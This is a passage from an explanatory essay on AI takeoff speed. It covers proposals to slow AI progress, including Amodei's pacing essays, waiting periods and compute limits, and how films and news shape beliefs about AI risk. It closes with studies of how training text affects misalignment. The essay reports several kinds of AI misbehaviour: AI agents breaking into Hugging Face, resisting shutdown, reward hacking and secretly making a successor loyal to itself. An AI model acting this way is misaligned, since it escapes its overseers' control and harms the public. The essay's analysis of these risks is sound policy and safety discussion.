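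Acting quickly after a shock can also produce bad rules. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In both cases, people had years to correct the mistake.

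Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Legislators could debate emergency powers and their limits now, so that officials could use them within days rather than years. Officials would still need to see the evidence in time. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to take over a leading company's research during 2027.

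## Whether a slower takeoff would be safer, and proposals to slow it

Governments may not be ready when AI can take over AI research, so some people want to slow AI progress until governments are ready. This makes sense only if a slower takeoff would be safer. Most writers on the subject think it would, but a slower takeoff has dangers of its own.

### Why a slower takeoff might be safer

In a slower takeoff, safety researchers would have more time and probably more colleagues. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think safety work could grow to perhaps hundreds of times the total done before takeoff. They conclude that anyone able to influence the speed should generally push for a slow takeoff. But they advise safety researchers to prepare for a fast one, because less other work would get done in time, so each early contribution would matter more.

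A slower takeoff would also keep rivals closer together in ability. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world. A lead in software doesn't translate directly into power, because armies still need factories and fuel. Cyberspace may be an exception. Chan and colleagues write that a state could turn a modest lead there into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might attack first or threaten to.

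Power could also become concentrated within a country. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI did their jobs, far fewer people would have to agree. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that even if companies succeed at alignment, a tiny group or a single person might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. In a slow takeoff, Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect developers to license their AI widely and competitors to catch up, which would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now.

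### Why it might be more dangerous

If more organisations have powerful AI, more of them can make a terrible mistake. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 2% with one organisation and 18% with ten. Over five years with ten organisations, it is 64%.

That calculation assumes companies learn nothing. If each company halved its risk every year, the five-year figure would fall to 32%. It also assumes that nobody can contain a catastrophe once it starts, but organisations with equally good AI might contain it. So a slow takeoff with many competitors is safer only if they learn quickly or can restrain one another.

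Gradual change can also escape scrutiny. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN switched on its largest particle collider, they checked whether it could destroy the Earth. A slow takeoff may have no such obvious moment before which to check for danger. If each version of an AI is 5% more dangerous than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the thirtieth is more than four times as dangerous as the original. Regulators could avoid this problem by comparing each version with a fixed limit instead of with the previous version. Small steps also make each new system easier for engineers to understand, because it differs only slightly from one they know.

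*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most developed case that slow change can be disastrous. It argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever schemed or seized power. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also serve people because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and spread it.

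If AI became cheaper and better at all this work, the dependence would weaken. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. As people lost influence in one area, they would also lose it in others. For example, companies that earned most of their money from AI labour could lobby for laws that suited them, and a government funded by taxes on those companies would have less reason to listen to unemployed citizens. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they need their taxpayers less and often give them less say.

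Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that this would happen if developers solved alignment cheaply. People could ask their AI systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to defend their interests, and owners of companies and land could keep their property while AI managed it. This reply is strong for people who own assets or have access to good AI, but weaker for everyone else. A warning alone also doesn't solve the problem of competition, because every country might see that it was handing too much to AI and still fear being the first to stop.

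Gradual disempowerment is a weak argument for a fast takeoff, because AI would replace human labour in a fast takeoff too, and people would have less time to change the rules. But it suggests that a slow takeoff could end badly if people used the time only to prevent sudden disasters.

### Early or late, fast or slow

The date when takeoff begins matters as well as its speed, which gives four combinations:

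| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Little time to prepare, then years to work with near-human AI | Little time to prepare, then months to react |
| **Late** | Decades to prepare, then years to work with near-human AI | Decades to prepare, perhaps for the wrong kind of AI, then months to react |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that many people at the company considered an early start with a slow takeoff the safest combination. A late start with a slow takeoff looks better still, but people who favour starting early argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. When Altman wrote, only a few companies could build the best models. Most were Western and took the risks seriously, so they had a better chance of coordinating than a larger and more varied group would have later. Waiting could also let unused chips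 accumulate, which would make a fast takeoff more likely.

The argument also depends on time during takeoff being worth more than time before it, because researchers can by then study AI that resembles the dangerous kind. Suppose a month of work during takeoff is worth four months beforehand. Starting takeoff a year earlier is then worthwhile if it makes takeoff more than three months longer.

The argument for starting early is weakest in its assumption that an early start makes takeoff longer. If the speed depends mainly on how AI improves itself, companies that hurry lose preparation time without slowing takeoff. Events since 2023 offer little support for hurrying. AI research has accelerated, and more companies, several of them Chinese, have come close to the lead. If forecasts of full research automation within a year or two are right, it is mostly too late to choose between an early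 and a late takeoff, and people can now influence only its speed.

### Amodei's proposals and commitments

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons, AI's growing contribution to its own development and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

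Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

The essay sets out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law prevents competitors from coordinating. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators. Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which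 experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which followed on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced models. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

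Amodei also announced two steps that Anthropic would take on its own. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) from theft. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this second commitment, which Amodei describes as an experiment.

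### Why the delays would gain so little time

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic's delay of a training run should set its research back by less than the length of the delay, mainly because the research continues in the meantime. Its staff and existing models can keep testing ideas, and the next model will benefit from whatever they find. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If that model would make research 6% faster, then in six weeks without it researchers do 42 days of work at the old speed instead of the equivalent of 44.5, a loss of about two and a half days. If it would make research 50% faster, they lose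 the equivalent of 21 days and need two weeks with the new model to catch up.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the six-week delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another replies that employees would probably expose such a public deception. Either way, the company could use the time to improve its security, which would be worthwhile even if progress didn't slow.

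The 14-day wait has a larger effect if companies keep to it throughout takeoff, because it then also applies to later models, which speed up research much more. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones.

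| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to AI that can take over AI research | Delay to AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These estimates are uncertain, and their agreement doesn't independently confirm them because they rely on the same modelling. The longer wait would still gain far less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Häggström, who wants companies to stop completely, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits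 would add only 84 days.

A waiting period might make AI safer in other ways. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults take longer to appear. The company could keep training the model in the meantime, because blocking training would let better algorithms pile up unused and discourage companies from submitting versions for testing.

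Lifland would rather limit the share of a company's computing power that it may use for AI research. Such a limit slows research all the time, whichever model does it. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving the compute for experiments would slow software progress to about 73% of its previous speed. If AI did all the research labour on the same chips, halving the chips would also halve the labour, and progress would slow to half its previous speed.

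### Plans for governments

Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments. The first is to track how far AI has automated AI research. Companies could report how much of the research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Outside auditors could test systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company permanently, as American inspectors do at nuclear power stations.

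The second priority is to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could allow further development only with good monitoring, or limit how fast capabilities may increase. They could arrange with data centres to pause particular research projects in an emergency, and require companies to test some automated research systems on computers with no outside connection. They could also pay for alignment research and treatments for neglected diseases if companies did too little. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share reports of incidents and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

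The third is to prepare for whatever happens anyway. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. They also want citizens and civil society to have AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state.

The first priority makes sense even to someone who doubts that an explosion is coming, because the reports would help show whether it is. The second is more contentious, and Chan and colleagues mostly list options without choosing among them.

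*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, presents "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Countries make all AI research public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down.

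Public research would make cheating easier to spot and prevent one company from getting far ahead in secret. But it would also let anyone with enough chips learn how to build dangerous AI, so the plan depends heavily on governments knowing where the chips are. The project wrote the plan as a detailed story partly because that form helps expose problems like this one.

Prime Minister Burnham's proposal is broader and much less specific. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

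- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers report risks and incidents openly and quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These would probably be acceptable to more governments than Plan A. The compact could improve visibility, but none of its four guardrails sets a speed limit, so it might not slow takeoff at all.

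### Objections and replies

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, delaying it by a year would result in about 10 million more deaths. A 1-in-800 chance of human extinction has the same expected death toll in a world of 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points. People who think the risk is already lower than that, or that an extra year wouldn't reduce it, have good reason to object.

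The objection that rivals would carry on is harder to answer. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, about three months behind the best public closed models. A leader nine months ahead can delay by at most nine months before a rival that keeps its pace catches up, so a slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole American lead.

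A comment on StanislavKrym's post shows why a company might refuse to stop alone. A company that thinks the future has an 80% chance of going well if it wins the race, but only 60% if a rival wins, would expect stopping to make things worse. Its rivals can reason the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

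Amodei argues that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better safety practices, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this. But he agrees with Amodei that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the country has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips. Rivals may also slow down without outside pressure if they depend on copying the leaders' models.

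The AI Futures Project thinks a lead of this size is not enough, because making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China, then resume as slowly as possible without losing to China if the talks fail. This plan accounts for the rivalry with China, but it depends on people recognising in time that talks have failed. As a start, the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

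Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheating. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to improve the next model. A limit on research compute depends on that distinction. Embedded evaluators could examine the records if companies weren't able to cancel such checks, as Anthropic did with one of METR's. Finding a secret project in another country would be much harder. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop the tools for this before they need them.

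Finally, a government could abuse the power to halt research. For example, Chan and colleagues say badly designed rules could let it slow every company except a favourite, creating the concentration of power that a slowdown is partly supposed to prevent. Amodei would let the government block dangerous models, but only through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge themselves.

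Rules that set the same numerical limit for every company leave officials less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions do, but they can still have unequal effects. If every company may use 30% of its chips for research, for example, the company with the most chips keeps its advantage. Legislators could also make the powers to impose such limits expire unless they vote to renew them, so officials would have to keep justifying the restrictions in public.

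## How films, fiction and news shape beliefs about AI risk

The voters and officials who decide whether to slow a takeoff rely partly on stories about it, including films, novels, news reports and the scenarios that forecasters write to make their expectations concrete. Developers also train AI on many of these stories, which might affect how it behaves.

### What happens in the stories

People imagined intelligent machines long before they could build any. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces the idea back to the golden servants in Homer's *Iliad*. In *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", the robots rebel and destroy their masters. Real computers also caused alarm. According to Oxford University Press (2018), newspapers of Alan Turing's day predicted that thinking machines would make many workers redundant, and called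 an early version of his ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. AI might let people live much longer, but they might lose their humanity in the process. It might free them from work or make them useless. It might satisfy their desires so well that they stop needing one another. It might give them power over their enemies, or it might rise up against humans. Much depends on who is in control. The Royal Society describes an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles that also found control and its loss to be a recurring theme in films about AI.

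An uprising is one of the four fears, but it supplies the best-known images. Many British news outlets illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator, whereas the usual image of an intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy, friendly robot cat. The Royal Society gives practical reasons for the typical Western plot. Film-makers need something to show on screen, so they portray AI as a human-shaped robot. Stories need conflict, because a world where nothing goes wrong is dull. Films also cost a lot, so studios copy earlier successes.

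AI experts mostly worry about risks other than machines that hate people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose, from a list of 24 kinds of risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), the centralisation of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). People could use AI to cause all three kinds of harm. The Singularity Institute thought that even an AI takeover would more plausibly come from indifference than from hatred.

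### How fast the machines take over

In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military computer Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war.

Part of the Skynet story is close to what researchers fear. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. But it doesn't need self-awareness or Skynet's humanoid killers to be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies, and investigators could see that they were dangerous without deciding whether they were conscious.

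The film also leaves out the weaker systems that Christiano expects to come first, and the smaller accidents that people could learn from. Someone who knew about AI only from such plots might expect the danger to begin at one obvious moment and see no reason to act before then.

A crisis of a few weeks fits a two-hour film better than one of thirty years, whichever is more likely, so film plots aren't evidence about how fast a real takeoff would be. A story about a fast takeoff also doesn't need a hostile AI. In *Her* (2013), a voice assistant outgrows her user within months and leaves with the other AIs without attacking anyone.

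Some stories describe slow change. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people depend on a vast machine for everything and come to worship it, until it breaks down. The BBC series *Years and Years* (2019) follows a family over about fifteen years, and one of its dark themes, according to the Church Times, is the way AI enters people's homes unnoticed. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about people who spend years raising digital creatures. Forster's story in particular resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stop mattering without anyone rebelling.

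These quieter plots are much less famous, and some experts think the public therefore has the wrong danger in mind. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the top misconception is that catastrophe would come from rogue AI instead of slow harms that accumulate. Another worried more that people rule out catastrophe altogether.

### What surveys can show

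*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) tested how widely the British public shared the eight hopes and fears. It surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. People who had heard of AI read a one-sentence version of each idea, said whether they had come across it before, and then rated how they felt about it and how likely it was on ten-point scales. The table counts the three most concerned ratings as "concerned" and the three highest likelihood ratings as "likely".

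| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
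| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Only a fifth of respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but half found the idea worrying, as many as worried about being replaced. Apparently, people can be frightened by an idea the first time they hear it, even if they haven't spent years seeing it in films.

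There are some hints that fiction shapes beliefs about AI. When respondents described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, which are much more common in films about AI than in AI research. Men were more likely than women to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (48% against 39%), perhaps because science fiction has mostly been aimed at boys. But people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard of this idea, even though British tabloids use Terminator pictures especially often. Only 14 respondents mentioned a work of fiction, which Cave and colleagues consider too few to support any conclusion.

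A strong link between films and fear wouldn't show that films cause the fear, because viewers choose what to watch. Anthony Leiserowitz faced this problem in a 2004 study of the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Americans who had seen the film worried more about climate change than those who hadn't, even after he controlled for their politics and background, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it.

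### Experiments with headlines

Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning what people see. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some from Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in wording would not affect the results.

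Headlines about a threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are about 6–7% of the scale's range. The effect is modest, but the participants had read only a few lines.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such headlines distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In the first experiment, the headlines also led people to rate AI as slightly more capable of causing these present harms. The best evidence of distraction comes from the second experiment, where people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

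The experiments tested 69 hypotheses, so the 0.42-point result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of the 69 tests would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make individuals care less about bias or job losses. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open what happens to research funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. A minister with limited time might spend it on rogue AI even if voters remained just as concerned about bias and job losses. We also can't infer much about films from the experiments, because films last longer, move people more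 and stay in their memory for years.

People who believe a catastrophe is possible may still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the story. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, though their tests don't show whether those risks are larger. Several of them work for campaigning or policy organisations, so they have both practical experience of persuasion and a stake in it.

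Americans' stated fears fit this finding. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the most common fears were losing jobs to AI (64%) and becoming mentally dependent on it (56%), rather than the robot uprising that films have shown for decades.

### The gap between AI company staff and the public

Experience of AI may shape beliefs more than stories do. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The groups had similar views of what AI can do now, but 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

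Both groups grew up with much the same films, so fiction is unlikely to explain most of this gap. Their use of AI differs more. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

The survey can't show that experience causes the difference. Some researchers told Field and colleagues that strong believers in rapid progress tend to join AI companies. Staff then have a financial reason to keep believing, though they may also know about unreleased models. Still, forecasts from outside the industry have mostly been too cautious in recent years, so the public may have the less accurate picture.

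### Stories that reached officials

A story can matter without changing public opinion if it reaches one powerful person. The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David that June and, a few days later, asked his most senior general, John Vessey, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

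Each step from film to policy is documented in this case, but Reagan's question led to action because the danger was real and experts already understood it. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had warned about such break-ins in 1967. The film brought that warning to a president's attention, and nobody knows how much longer the government would have taken to act without the film. One flaw in the directive was that it gave the National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency, a large role in protecting civilian computers. Congress cut that role back in 1987.

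There is weaker evidence for the influence of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), whose villain is a rogue AI called the Entity. When President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the film at Camp David and found more to worry about. But Biden was already concerned about AI. He had met AI experts in June, before the film came out, and his staff had been negotiating safety commitments with AI companies. According to the same report, he had also seen fake images of himself and heard how AI can clone a voice. The film may have added some urgency to an order that was already coming.

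Officials sometimes borrow solutions rather than fears from fiction. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* quotes Dihal saying that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are supposed to stop robots from harming people. Dihal finds this "slightly terrifying" because Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device. The reference alone doesn't show that the Navy planned to rely on the laws.

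In May 2025, weeks after *AI 2027* was published, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The scenario centres on the same dilemma, so it may have influenced him, but rivalry with China was already a common theme in Washington. Two months later the administration published a plan to speed up American AI, so if the scenario affected policy, it wasn't in the direction its authors wanted.

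Longer works have since made the case to a wider audience. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, with endorsements from the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* interviews both company leaders and their critics. Endorsements and cinema releases are evidence that a message has spread, but not that it changed any official's decisions.

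### Whether scenarios mislead or prepare people

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that people make a mistake he called generalizing from fictional evidence. Historical cases are evidence because they happened, but a writer chooses what happens in a story, so *The Terminator* is not evidence of how likely a robot war is. People still start from the film when they think about AI. They ask whether AI will be like the Terminator and then adjust their answer a little, when they should not have started from the film.

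In a related study in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability because the invasion made a suspension easier to imagine. That can't be right, since a suspension after an invasion is only one of the ways relations could be suspended.

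A scenario such as *AI 2027* is open to the same objection, even though it is based on forecasts. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, every step is plausible, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. A reader who finds each step convincing can easily conclude that the whole story is likely. *AI 2027* has two endings, which helps, but they share the same events until late 2027. Readers see two ways people might respond to a fast takeoff, but no version in which takeoff is slow.

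Defenders of scenarios argue that they can be useful even if they don't come true, just as a fire drill is useful even if no fire ever starts where it is held. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios that included a sharp rise in oil prices, and admirers credit them with helping the company react quickly when one came in 1973. This example is popular partly because the planning worked, and people seldom retell the scenarios that led companies to prepare for the wrong thing.

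Writing a scenario also forces writers to fill gaps they could leave open in an argument. An essayist can write that "governments would respond", but a storyteller has to decide which official finds out, on what day, and what that official can legally do. This benefit doesn't depend on the dates being right. *AI 2027* still offers it, even though events in 2025 moved more slowly than the scenario predicted.

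A scenario can help people discover what could go wrong, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely that is. Readers can avoid relying too much on one scenario by asking whether a precaution would still help if events went differently. Rules for reporting incidents would be useful whether takeoff lasted one year or ten, but a plan to act only when one company pulls far ahead would be useless if five companies advanced together.

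### The charge that AI risk is science fiction or marketing

Critics sometimes dismiss AI risk as fiction, but fiction has also described things that later became real, such as flying machines and journeys to the Moon. The City AM column *Malevolent superintelligence?* compares Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns all the world's resources into paperclips to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem from 1797. In both, a servant carries out an order far too literally, but the danger can be real even though a poet imagined something like it first.

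An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a more careful version of the objection, observing that the thought experiments in Bostrom's book are wonderful stories and therefore easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. This is a good reason not to judge any risk by how good a story it makes, including dull risks, which may be larger than the attention they get suggests.

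In 2023 the journal *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Anyone setting the subject aside therefore has to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, and calling it hypothetical doesn't do that. This argument doesn't show that the risk is high, and it could justify worrying about almost anything if applied without asking for some evidence.

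Other critics suspect that warnings about extinction are a sales technique. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may impress investors, and talk of distant dangers could draw regulators' attention away from present ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds the causal steps weak. Investment and concern about extinction both rose after ChatGPT came out, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. The paper accepts that executives who call for self-regulation while resisting laws could distract from current harms.

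The history of the idea also counts against the marketing theory. Good wrote about keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control in 1965, when nobody had one to sell, and some of the most alarmed people today want the companies to stop. Commercial motives are still a reason to be cautious about particular statements. Investors care whether a company's AI is speeding up its research, so outside checks such as METR's are much better evidence than the company's own announcement.

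### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, news about dangerous AI and research papers on how AI might deceive people. A model trained on many accounts of AI assistants betraying their users might learn that this is how AI assistants behave. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a narrow version of the idea in January 2025. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. The models became more inclined to reward hack. Further training, like that which companies give their products, removed the worst behaviour, but a slight effect on the models' reasoning remained.

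Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

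Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between a good and a bad action. One question came from a passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI called Agent-4 designs its successor. The model had to choose between making its own successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to itself. The invented documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. Tice and colleagues left the other situations out of the documents to see whether the effects would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

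| Training text | Situations in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples did little harm. They raised the rate at which the model chose the bad action from 45% to 51%, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and had no effect on the other questions. The good examples had a far larger effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

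After post-training, the model trained with extra bad examples chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to recognise it. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, they still made the model choose the bad action more often after post-training. The good examples kept most of their benefit. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

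It is unclear how much of this is due to fiction. The filter removed about 9% of the training text, including both ordinary articles about AI and passages about evil machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Removing either might have caused the improvement. Tice and colleagues also tried training on novels with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. The novels worked much less well than the short documents, possibly because most of a novel is about other things, and possibly because the documents closely resembled the test.

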